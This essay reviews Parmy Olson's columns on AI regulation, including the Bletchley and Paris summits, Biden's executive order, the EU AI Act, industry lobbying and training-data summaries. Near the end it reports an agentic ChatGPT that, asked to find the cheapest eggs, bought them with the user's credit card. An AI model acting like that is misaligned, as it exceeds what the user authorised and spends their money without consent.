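# Parmy Olson on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and industry lobbying

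## Who Parmy Olson is, and AI rules in 2023

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion. She covers artificial intelligence (AI), social media and technology regulation, and since 2023 she has written repeatedly about how governments should regulate the companies that build AI. According to her publisher's biography, Pan Macmillan's *Parmy Olson*, she has followed AI since 2016, when she covered Silicon Valley for Forbes magazine, and she then became a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Her book *Supremacy* follows the rivalry between Demis Hassabis, who runs the London laboratory Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award in December 2024 (Roush, 2024). An earlier book, *We Are Anonymous* (2012), is about the hacker collective Anonymous.

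### Voluntary commitments and binding rules

Much of the debate Olson took part in concerns the difference between voluntary commitments and binding rules. A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a voluntary commitment to the White House to have internal and outside experts test their new AI systems for security risks before release, though no statute required such tests.

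Voluntary promises and binding rules overlap in practice. A company may keep a promise because it expects a law to follow if it doesn't, and a legal duty achieves little if the responsible agency lacks the staff to enforce it. The difference is clearest when a company refuses to act, because the government can compel it only under a binding rule.

### The choices in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring heads of government were discussing AI. In March 2023 a group of AI experts called for a six-month pause in development. In May, according to The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit*, hundreds of executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a letter that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

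The European Union was furthest along in regulating AI. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, a binding law that sets duties according to how risky a system or model is. This approach was slower than the non-binding alternatives, but legislators were close to finishing the law by mid-2023.

Britain chose a lighter approach. In a white paper (a statement of policy plans) of 29 March 2023, ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *Unlocking innovation* (2024), the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority would each handle AI in their own field, with no new AI regulator or specific set of AI rules. The regulators were to follow five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance;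 and contestability and redress (the ability to challenge a harmful decision). At first the principles had no statutory force, so regulators could act on them only through powers they already held. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, described the aim as encouraging AI firms to set up in Britain, but noted that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had grown warier by June, when he spoke of developing "safe AI".

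The United States had no general AI law. *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed President Joe Biden's reliance on executive power to Congress's failure to agree on legislation. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote, so it is quick, but it can draw only on powers the president already has, and the next president can cancel it.

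### Olson's case for British rules

In June 2023 Sunak announced in Washington that Britain would host the first global summit on AI regulation, and argued that the country should "lead the way" on the subject. Olson responded on 16 June in *Let the British Government Write AI's Rules* (Olson, 2023). She conceded that it was hard not to cringe at the claim, because AI would affect countries in different ways and Brexit had hardly inspired confidence in British policymaking. But she argued that Brexit was part of the reason Britain could do the job. She wrote that AI was moving fast and threatened to create more bias and inequality, so governments needed ideas for guidelines at once. Britain, she argued, had the expertise and infrastructure to draw them up, and could do so quickly because it was outside the EU.

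Olson's argument relied heavily on comparing Britain with the EU and the United States. According to The Week's summary of the column, she expected the EU's law to take another two years to come into force and thought "aggressive Silicon Valley lobbying" made an independent American AI regulator unlikely any time soon. Britain had a record of moving fast on technology governance, a strong commercial law sector, and Google DeepMind, whose technologists regularly advised the government. British rules could be "a temperate middle ground" between a European approach she considered onerous and a more permissive American one.

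The claim about speed is the easier one to accept. A single national government with a parliamentary majority can usually legislate faster than 27 member states and a European Parliament. Olson was also roughly right about the timing of the EU law, which entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due later. But less than three months before her column, the British government had announced that it did not intend to write a specific set of AI rules, so its ability to legislate quickly was of limited use.

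Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubted that other countries would adopt any rules Britain wrote. In an article for The Conversation that the media-law blog Inforrm republished that summer, he noted that critics had called the white paper lax, already outdated and short of detail, and that the Information Commissioner's Office, one of the regulators it relied on, had pointed out shortcomings. He thought the EU would have the advantage of moving first. Japan had adopted a principles-based approach in 2019, so countries that wanted a lighter model already had one, and the EU and the United States had just set up three joint expert groups to coordinate their own policies. He also questioned Britain's motives, because it was spending £100 million on a taskforce meant to secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models (the large models behind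 products such as ChatGPT), which gave it a commercial interest in the rules it proposed to write for other countries.

Grey (2023) raised a separate objection to the Brexit argument a week before Olson's column about Sunak's ambition to lead on AI regulation. Grey argued that Britain could have proposed itself for the role as an EU member and would have been better placed to do so. This is partly because American companies comply with EU rules to sell to the EU's consumers, and Britain alone is a much smaller market. The Economist, which The Week quoted alongside Olson, raised doubts about Britain's resources, saying that American firms dominated AI and attracted capital and people, while Britain lacked the clusters of specialised chips needed to train large models.

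These objections weaken the claim that Britain could write rules for the world more than the claim that it has useful expertise. Olson's reasons for thinking Britain could draft good rules quickly are sound enough, but she gives no reason why Washington or Brussels would adopt them. In May 2026, she again wrote that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI, in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026).

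### The Bletchley Park summit

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The summit produced a declaration, a statement on testing and a new British institute. It also led to plans for further summits in South Korea and France, and for a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

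The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), mainly concerns "frontier" AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They held that developers of such models bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged companies to be open about their plans for managing the risks. The declaration placed no legal duty on companies, and each country kept its own approach to regulation.

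On the second day, ten countries and the EU, a smaller group that did not include China, agreed the statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten company names beside them, covering nine separate firms because Google owns Google DeepMind: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. He said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that only the developers had tested their models until then, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

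The wording is weaker than that. Governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments "plan", depending on their circumstances, to invest in the capacity to run them. They accepted that tests should take place before and after release, but no company undertakes in the text to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to hold one back if it fails. The governments also said their role was to see that outside evaluations happen for models developed in their own countries. Most of the leading developers were American, so on a plain reading the main responsibility fell to the US government, although countries where companies deploy a model kept the right to protect their own citizens. Britain's access to American models therefore depended on the companies' goodwill. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*,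 Sunak (2023) welcomed their agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

By the definitions above, this was a voluntary commitment, and a loose one. One participant, Australia's deputy prime minister Richard Marles, welcomed the plan but said in the same UK government press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

The most tangible result was the AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched to test advanced models and research their safety. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its first task was to prepare a process for evaluating the models that companies would release in 2024. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

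Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day of the Bletchley summit, judged it favourably in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He granted that both documents were thin on detail and said nobody should have expected them to be legally binding, but he thought the alternative was no discussion at all. He argued that the engineers who built the internet had never discussed security in this way, and that the world was still suffering cyberattacks as a result. The summit had created a group of officials and experts with a framework and dates for further meetings, and bureaucracies respond to deadlines. He also defended the invitation to China, because no set of principles could be called global without its signature.

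*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, criticized the declaration much more harshly, calling it a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" that added nothing to the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had adopted in 2021. It said the testing agreement could have more substance if governments implemented it in time and secured real cooperation from the companies.

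The two verdicts are closer than their tone suggests. Neither identifies an enforceable obligation in either document, and they differ on how much a first meeting is worth without one. The Lowy criticism of the declaration is largely fair, though Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* pointed out that only a text that bland could have won the signatures of the United States, China and the EU together. Forrester complained instead that the summit dwelt on speculative catastrophes and offered nothing of substance on harms already happening, such as wrongful arrests caused by algorithms. That complaint is closer to Olson's June column, which opened with bias and inequality.

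We found no 2023 column by Olson on the summit or on the American order that preceded it. In December 2025, she recalled in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) that Sunak had once thought AI risky enough to organise the Bletchley summit, and reported that he had since come to oppose regulation.

### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. Chilson (2024), in *Chilson Testimony*, told a House of Representatives committee that the order, at almost 20,000 words, was the third longest in American history. Its subjects included national security, privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and labour, and most of it addressed the government itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole text the day after the signing and wrote in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded a lot of reports, almost entirely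 from federal employees.

One part of the order did bind companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. A company training a sufficiently powerful model had to tell the government about the training, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of the model's safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

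The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, to decide which models counted. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the threshold applied to the total number performed while training a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because of the fear that such models could help someone make a weapon. When Biden signed the order, the general threshold was above the estimated training total of every public model, so the duty was aimed at the next generation. A practical advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate it before training begins, but it is only a rough proxy for danger, since a smaller model trained on the wrong material may do more harm than a larger one.

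The binding duty was also narrow. A company had to report its test results, but the order set no standard that a model had to pass and gave no official the power to block a release. In Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, the journalist Casey Newton recalled concluding that the government was so far regulating the industry gently and on its own terms. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, instead warned in *Safety First* that agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime" while Congress stood aside.

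CSIS and the R Street Institute asked how the government would enforce the order, and R Street added that a new president could cancel it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never written the reporting duty into law, so that duty lapsed with the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

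## The EU AI Act and the lobbying against it, 2023 to 2024

The EU put its rules into a statute, so unlike Biden's order, they did not depend on who held office. But the European Commission's 2021 proposal barely dealt with models like the one behind ChatGPT, because it classified AI by use. It would have banned a few applications, placed strict duties on high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or education) and left nearly everything else alone. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, fits badly into this scheme because its developer can't know whether a customer will use it to write birthday poems or to screen job applicants.

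### How the law came to cover general-purpose models

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes in detail how this changed. The Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published the report in November 2023, while the negotiations were still under way. In late 2022 the Council, where the member states' governments sit, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the difficult details to the Commission. In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

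By June the Parliament had settled on a compromise. General-purpose AI would not be high-risk by default, but developers of "foundation models", the term then in use, would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of text and image generators would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then spent six months reconciling their three versions and agreed on a text in December 2023.

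### What developers must do

The final law, as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, places four duties on every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
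- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting rightsholders who opt out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Developers who release a model openly, with its weights (the numbers that training produces), are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law's definition of that risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission can also designate models below that line, for example because of their number of users. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing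 (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), to assess and reduce the systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A company does not need official approval before it releases a model. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

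### What OpenAI asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. A month later, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME on what OpenAI had been telling European officials in private. TIME had obtained documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting with three OpenAI employees and a seven-page paper that the company sent that September, two months before it released ChatGPT.

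OpenAI mainly asked that the law not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company wrote of ChatGPT's precursor, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It also wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work, and argued that labelling such content was enough. It asked for exceptions in employment and education, so that systems that drafted job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review would escape the stricter duties. It also wanted to update its models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

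The Parliament's text of June 2023 reflected the first two requests. On the third, Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told TIME that legislators had exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, a change that "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Perrigo did not report what happened to the fourth. The June text was the Parliament's negotiating position, though TIME called it final. The main point survived in the finished law, which does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

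It is harder to say how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing and some MEPs had objections of their own. The documents show that OpenAI asked for changes and that the text moved closer to what it wanted. OpenAI told TIME that it had sent the paper at the request of policymakers, that the law had changed a great deal since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson also said the company had supported the separate category for foundation models, so it did not oppose every rule for its products. Leufer, however, read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate".

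### Who met the legislators, and what they argued

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to measure the lobbying by counting meetings. It used data on MEPs' declared meetings, collected on 12 October 2023, and counted those whose description mentioned AI. Of 277 such meetings that year, 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten was with civil society groups. Commissioners and their senior staff had 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations, twelve with civil society groups and one with academics. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the group, gave the corporate shares as 66% for MEPs and 86% for commissioners and their staff in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, and put the share for MEPs in 2019 to 2022 at 56%.

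The group campaigns for governments to keep big technology companies away from lawmakers, much as they have done with tobacco companies, but its counts come from official disclosures that other people can check. The larger difficulty is that a meeting is evidence only of access, since an official may leave it unpersuaded. "Industry" is also a broad category. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that Europe's creative industries were lobbying for rules on foundation models because they wanted to know where the training data came from. Lobbyists at some of the industry meetings may well have argued for such rules.

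The companies' position papers are better evidence of what they wanted. Their main argument was that the law should regulate how AI is used, not the underlying technology. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Google later argued that rules for the most advanced models were like supervising the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. Regulating uses has some merit, because a company that uses a model to sort job applications knows far more about the applicants and the stakes than the developer does. But that company usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so a law aimed only at users would often make a business responsible for problems it couldn't fix.

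Microsoft called the proposed requirement to disclose a summary of copyrighted material "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta thought an AI law was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts from the duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that all three companies were facing copyright lawsuits at the time, which gave them another reason to keep their sources private.

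### The French, German and Italian proposal

Opposition from inside the EU came closer to stopping the rules. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy rejected binding duties for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves. Meyer explained that under this proposal the law would have covered ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

France and Germany each had a national company to protect. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within weeks. Cédric O, a co-founder who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was close to President Emmanuel Macron, handled its lobbying. O argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and of a productivity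 gap with the United States. The German company was Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. Social Europe reported that both start-ups had pressed their governments. The evidence is stronger for Mistral, whose lobbyist argued its case publicly, than for Aleph Alpha, where it consists mostly of Vranken's statement and the German government's known enthusiasm for the company.

The complaint about cost was reasonable, because compliance is harder for a new company with a few dozen employees than for Google. But it was a better argument for lighter duties on small developers than for an exemption that also covered OpenAI and Google. Voss, who had opposed the high-risk label in March, rejected the three governments' plan. He said even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking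 for. The Commission then offered a compromise that replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and kept documentation and official monitoring for the most powerful ones.

### Olson's column of December 2023

Olson wrote about the deal that month in *Small but welcome step in prying open AI’s black box*, after Bloomberg Opinion had seen a copy of the draft. She welcomed it mainly for the training-data summary. OpenAI had given only vague outlines of what went into ChatGPT, and she argued that this had helped the company avoid scrutiny over copyrighted works and biased data. As an example of bias, she cited a Stanford University study in which ChatGPT and another model wrote employment letters for imaginary people, describing a man as an "expert" and a woman as a "beauty". If companies had to disclose more about their data, researchers and regulators would have a better chance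 of finding where such problems began.

Olson called the law a "decent, if slightly half-baked, start" and said that policymakers "should be applauded for resisting corporate lobbying". That praise is fair for the last few weeks of negotiations, when negotiators rejected self-regulation and kept a disclosure duty that Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed. It is too generous about the previous eighteen months, when OpenAI and others got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems. In October negotiators were also considering regular checks by independent auditors for the most capable models, but Article 55 does not require them.

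Olson wrote that two of Europe's top AI companies had "lobbied hard" to weaken the transparency requirements, but did not name them. Mistral and Aleph Alpha are the obvious candidates. However, Meyer and Vranken described opposition to regulating foundation models in general, and the known objections specifically to disclosure came from the American companies.

Olson wrote that developers would report the summary to EU regulators, but Article 53 of the final law requires them to publish it, so authors and newspapers can read it too.

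### Her three unanswered questions

Olson mainly criticized the draft for calling for a summary that was "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". She thought this wording was vague enough to let companies avoid disclosing what kinds of personal data they train on, how common abusive or violent material is in their data, and how many content moderators they employ and in which languages.

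The wording she quoted remains almost unchanged in recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles. Article 53 mentions none of her three subjects, so whether providers had to cover them depended on the template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect.

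The template covers personal data only partly. A developer that obtained private datasets from third parties, other than under licence from rightsholders, must describe the nature of their content, and the template lists "personal data" as an example. For smaller public datasets, this detail is suggested but not required. A separate part covers whether the developer trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services those were. A reader might therefore learn that a model's training data includes personal data and roughly where it came from, but the company does not have to say whether that means names and addresses, medical details or private messages.

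The template is less useful for answering the question about abusive material. Its field on illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, requires only a general description of the measures to remove it, not figures. The field does not cover violent or degrading material that is legal.

The summary of training content has no field for content moderators. The closest field covers data that people labelled for the company, but companies are not asked for the number of labellers or their languages. Olson was asking about the people who police how customers use a tool, so a summary of training content was always an awkward place to report on them.

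Nearly three years after Olson singled out OpenAI in her column, the company filled in the template without answering any of her three questions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated the day before the model's European release in September. OpenAI states that it filters its data "to reduce personal information" but does not say what kinds remain. It ticks "no" for training on users' interactions with the model, presumably because nobody had used GPT-6 Astra yet, and then explains that it may use conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. It lists methods that its screening for illegal content "may include" but does not estimate how much it found. It gives no information about moderators.

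### What the summaries have disclosed so far

The template requires more detail about the websites a company copies, a subject Olson did not raise. Developers have to list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Other fields require much less detail. Developers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest of which is above 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only confirm that a licence exists and tick whether it covers text, images, audio or video. The Commission's reason was to protect trade secrets, which recital 107 also mentions.

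Large companies were slow to publish summaries of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. It scored four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. So a willing developer can write an informative summary using the template, though it is easier to be open about a model built on public data.

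Enforcement brought more summaries, but of lower quality. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), from the research group behind that study, gave most of them about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades are somewhat harsh because the scoring method treats the template's optional fields as compulsory. No developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the template requires it, and this finding doesn't depend on the scoring. OpenAI's September filing also omits the list, using phrases such as "legal and government resources" instead. Leaving it out is a failure to comply with the template, which is a different problem from the vague drafting that Olson criticised.

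More detail might not be enough either. Orr (2026) argued in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents does not explain why a company chose some data and discarded the rest, and that those choices decide whose interests suffer. This is a good objection to Olson's hope of tracing bias through the summaries, but it matters less to a publisher who only wants to know whether a company copied its website.

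The AI Office can fine a company that fills in the template badly, but the Commission has said it will not check individual works. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Its capacity is limited. Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

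### Dates, researchers and self-audit

Olson expected the law to come into force in 2025. It formally did so in 2024, but the duties she was writing about took effect in 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were to come later, and the EU has since postponed them. Olson also expected no similar regulation from the United States. Congress passed none, but California passed a law requiring developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and it took effect in January 2026.

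Olson was right about researchers. She had wanted academics and other outsiders to be able to audit training data, but Article 53 does not entitle them to do so. The technical documentation goes to authorities, who must keep it confidential, and researchers get the same public summary as everyone else. Leufer, who also appears in her column, compared this to the 15 years that campaigners had spent "begging social media platforms" for information about their algorithms.

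Her claim that companies would "essentially audit themselves" now needs more qualification. For most general-purpose models, the law still works roughly that way, with companies checking their own compliance without an outside examiner, although the AI Office can step in. For models with systemic risk, the code of practice of July 2025 adds a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The code is voluntary, and independent experts led the drafting. Developers who sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the law, and those who don't must demonstrate compliance by other means.

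Companies that sign that chapter must have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a company can skip the outside assessment if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get deep access, including to the model's internal computations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement goes further than Olson expected in 2023, but the company finds its own evaluators and, at least at first, decides for itself whether an exception applies. Martino Lena added that developers still choose what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose those choices.

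The outside evaluators also examine what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack. Olson's complaint was about the model's training data, which the code does not require outsiders to assess.

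## The Paris summit and the delay of the EU law, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, fourteen months after she welcomed the EU deal, Olson criticized the non-binding statement that closed the Paris AI summit. Representatives of more than 100 countries had attended the summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The hosts called it an "AI Action Summit" rather than a safety summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. In her column, which the Taipei Times carried, Olson wrote that the statement, signed by 60 countries, did almost nothing to make the technology safer. Its 799 words were mostly about economic opportunity, with vague goals such as making AI "trustworthy".

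Olson thought the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul had done better, because large companies had made specific commitments there to test their systems with a network of national safety institutes. This overstates what was agreed at Bletchley, where no company committed to handing over a particular model. In Seoul, in May 2024, sixteen companies made more definite promises to publish safety frameworks, state what level of risk they considered intolerable, and not release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But a company that broke these promises faced no legal penalty, so although the Paris statement was less ambitious, it removed no legal protection.

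### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Olson replied that the summit's statement was hardly excessive. She also disputed Vance's claim that the American industry was "just taking off", since Nvidia had an effective monopoly on AI chips and Microsoft and Alphabet controlled much of the cloud infrastructure. She suspected that the real reason for the American refusal to sign was anxiety about China, where a small company, DeepSeek, had just released a cheap model that anyone could copy and that was as good as the latest version of ChatGPT.

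Olson was right about the statement, but her point doesn't fully answer Vance. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports that he was attacking the EU's rules. Those rules do impose costs. Large American companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft can bear them, but a start-up may not be able to.

She also wrote that putting growth before safety would sound ludicrous in healthcare, aviation or social media. The comparison works for medicines and aircraft, which need regulators' approval before sale. Social media is an odd addition, because platforms have never needed an American agency's approval to launch.

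Britain refused to sign for what seemed to be the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance", an objection Olson found more sensible. It is a better reason in principle, but Britain had no general AI law of its own, and refusing to sign did nothing to make the text clearer.

### What Olson wanted instead

Olson wanted the summit to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, so that they would have to test new systems before release and share the results. A law requiring this would have to specify which systems need testing, who runs the tests, who sees the results and what happens to a company that skips testing. It would also have to settle whether a bad result blocks the release, which Olson did not discuss.

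The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the European Commission can now get access to a model to check their work, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. However, the law sets no minimum result that models must achieve, and detailed results go to officials, not to the public. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

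Neither law makes outside testing a general condition of release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators. Constantin (2026) responded in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he wanted had become law in Europe in August 2025. That claim is slightly too strong, because the detailed requirement for outside evaluators is in the code of practice, which companies can decline to sign.

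Olson's second demand was a deadline for creating binding international laws. Governments would agree on a date for finishing a treaty, and each country that ratified it would then write the duties into its own law. One binding treaty already existed when she wrote, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but doesn't require developers to test advanced models before release.

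No treaty does what Olson asked for. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that in October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was still promising to seek an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Finland and Norway were leading a separate initiative, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. A treaty was the least realistic of Olson's demands, because it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, had just refused to sign even a non-binding statement.

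She also asked for clearer capability thresholds, meaning levels of "reasoning or speed, for instance" at which a system would need further audits. Regulators would choose a dangerous ability and a way to measure it, then set the score at which outside auditors must examine the model. Speed is a poor choice because a fast model may be harmless. A more useful threshold would be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without help.

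The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations measures the computation used to train a model, not its capabilities. Capabilities are harder to use as a trigger because a developer can measure them only once a model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. The law lets the Commission consider capabilities when it decides that a model poses a systemic risk, but it doesn't set a score. The capability thresholds Olson wanted do exist, but mostly companies set them, since those that sign the safety chapter of the code define their own risk levels.

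Olson ended by asking the next summit, which she wrongly placed "in Kigali, Rwanda", to establish more concrete oversight. That summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Kigali hosted a separate meeting, the Global AI Summit on Africa, in April 2025, which may explain the error.

### The seatbelt comparison

Olson argued that governments shouldn't wait for a calamity, recalling that it took thousands of deaths before seatbelts became mandatory in the 1960s. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but American regulators did not require seatbelts in all new cars until 1968. In 1984, New York became the first state to require drivers to wear them.

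The history supports the limited claim that an industry may be slow to adopt a safety measure that works, even a cheap one, and that people die in the meantime. This is a reasonable argument against relying on voluntary commitments alone.

The seat-belt comparison is weaker as an argument for any particular AI rule. By the 1960s, engineers had decades of data on how people died in crashes, and they could test a belt by crashing a car. Regulators were late in requiring a remedy that already existed. The worst risks from AI have no comparable record of accidents, and people agree much less on the remedy. A developer can run every test it knows and still miss a dangerous behaviour.

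In Olson's example of an AI error, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked a version of ChatGPT that could act on his computer to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen with his credit card for $31, including fees and a tip. Olson argued that such errors "can come out of nowhere". If so, tests before release will not catch all of them, and governments also need rules on reporting incidents and on who pays for the damage. However, the lack of an accident record is not a reason to wait. Regulators learned about car safety from crashes that each killed a few people, but they couldn't learn the same way from an accident that disabled a country's electricity grid.

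The usual reply to Olson's argument is that a government that acts early may write the wrong standard into law. For example, a federal rule prevented many 1974 model cars from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts, and it annoyed drivers so much that Congress abolished it within a year. The first draft of the EU AI Act had a similar problem with general-purpose models.

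The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) proposed an adaptive law. Officials would collect data on its results, and legislators would have to revise it if, for example, reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level. The same publication's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) also recommended humility and continuous learning.

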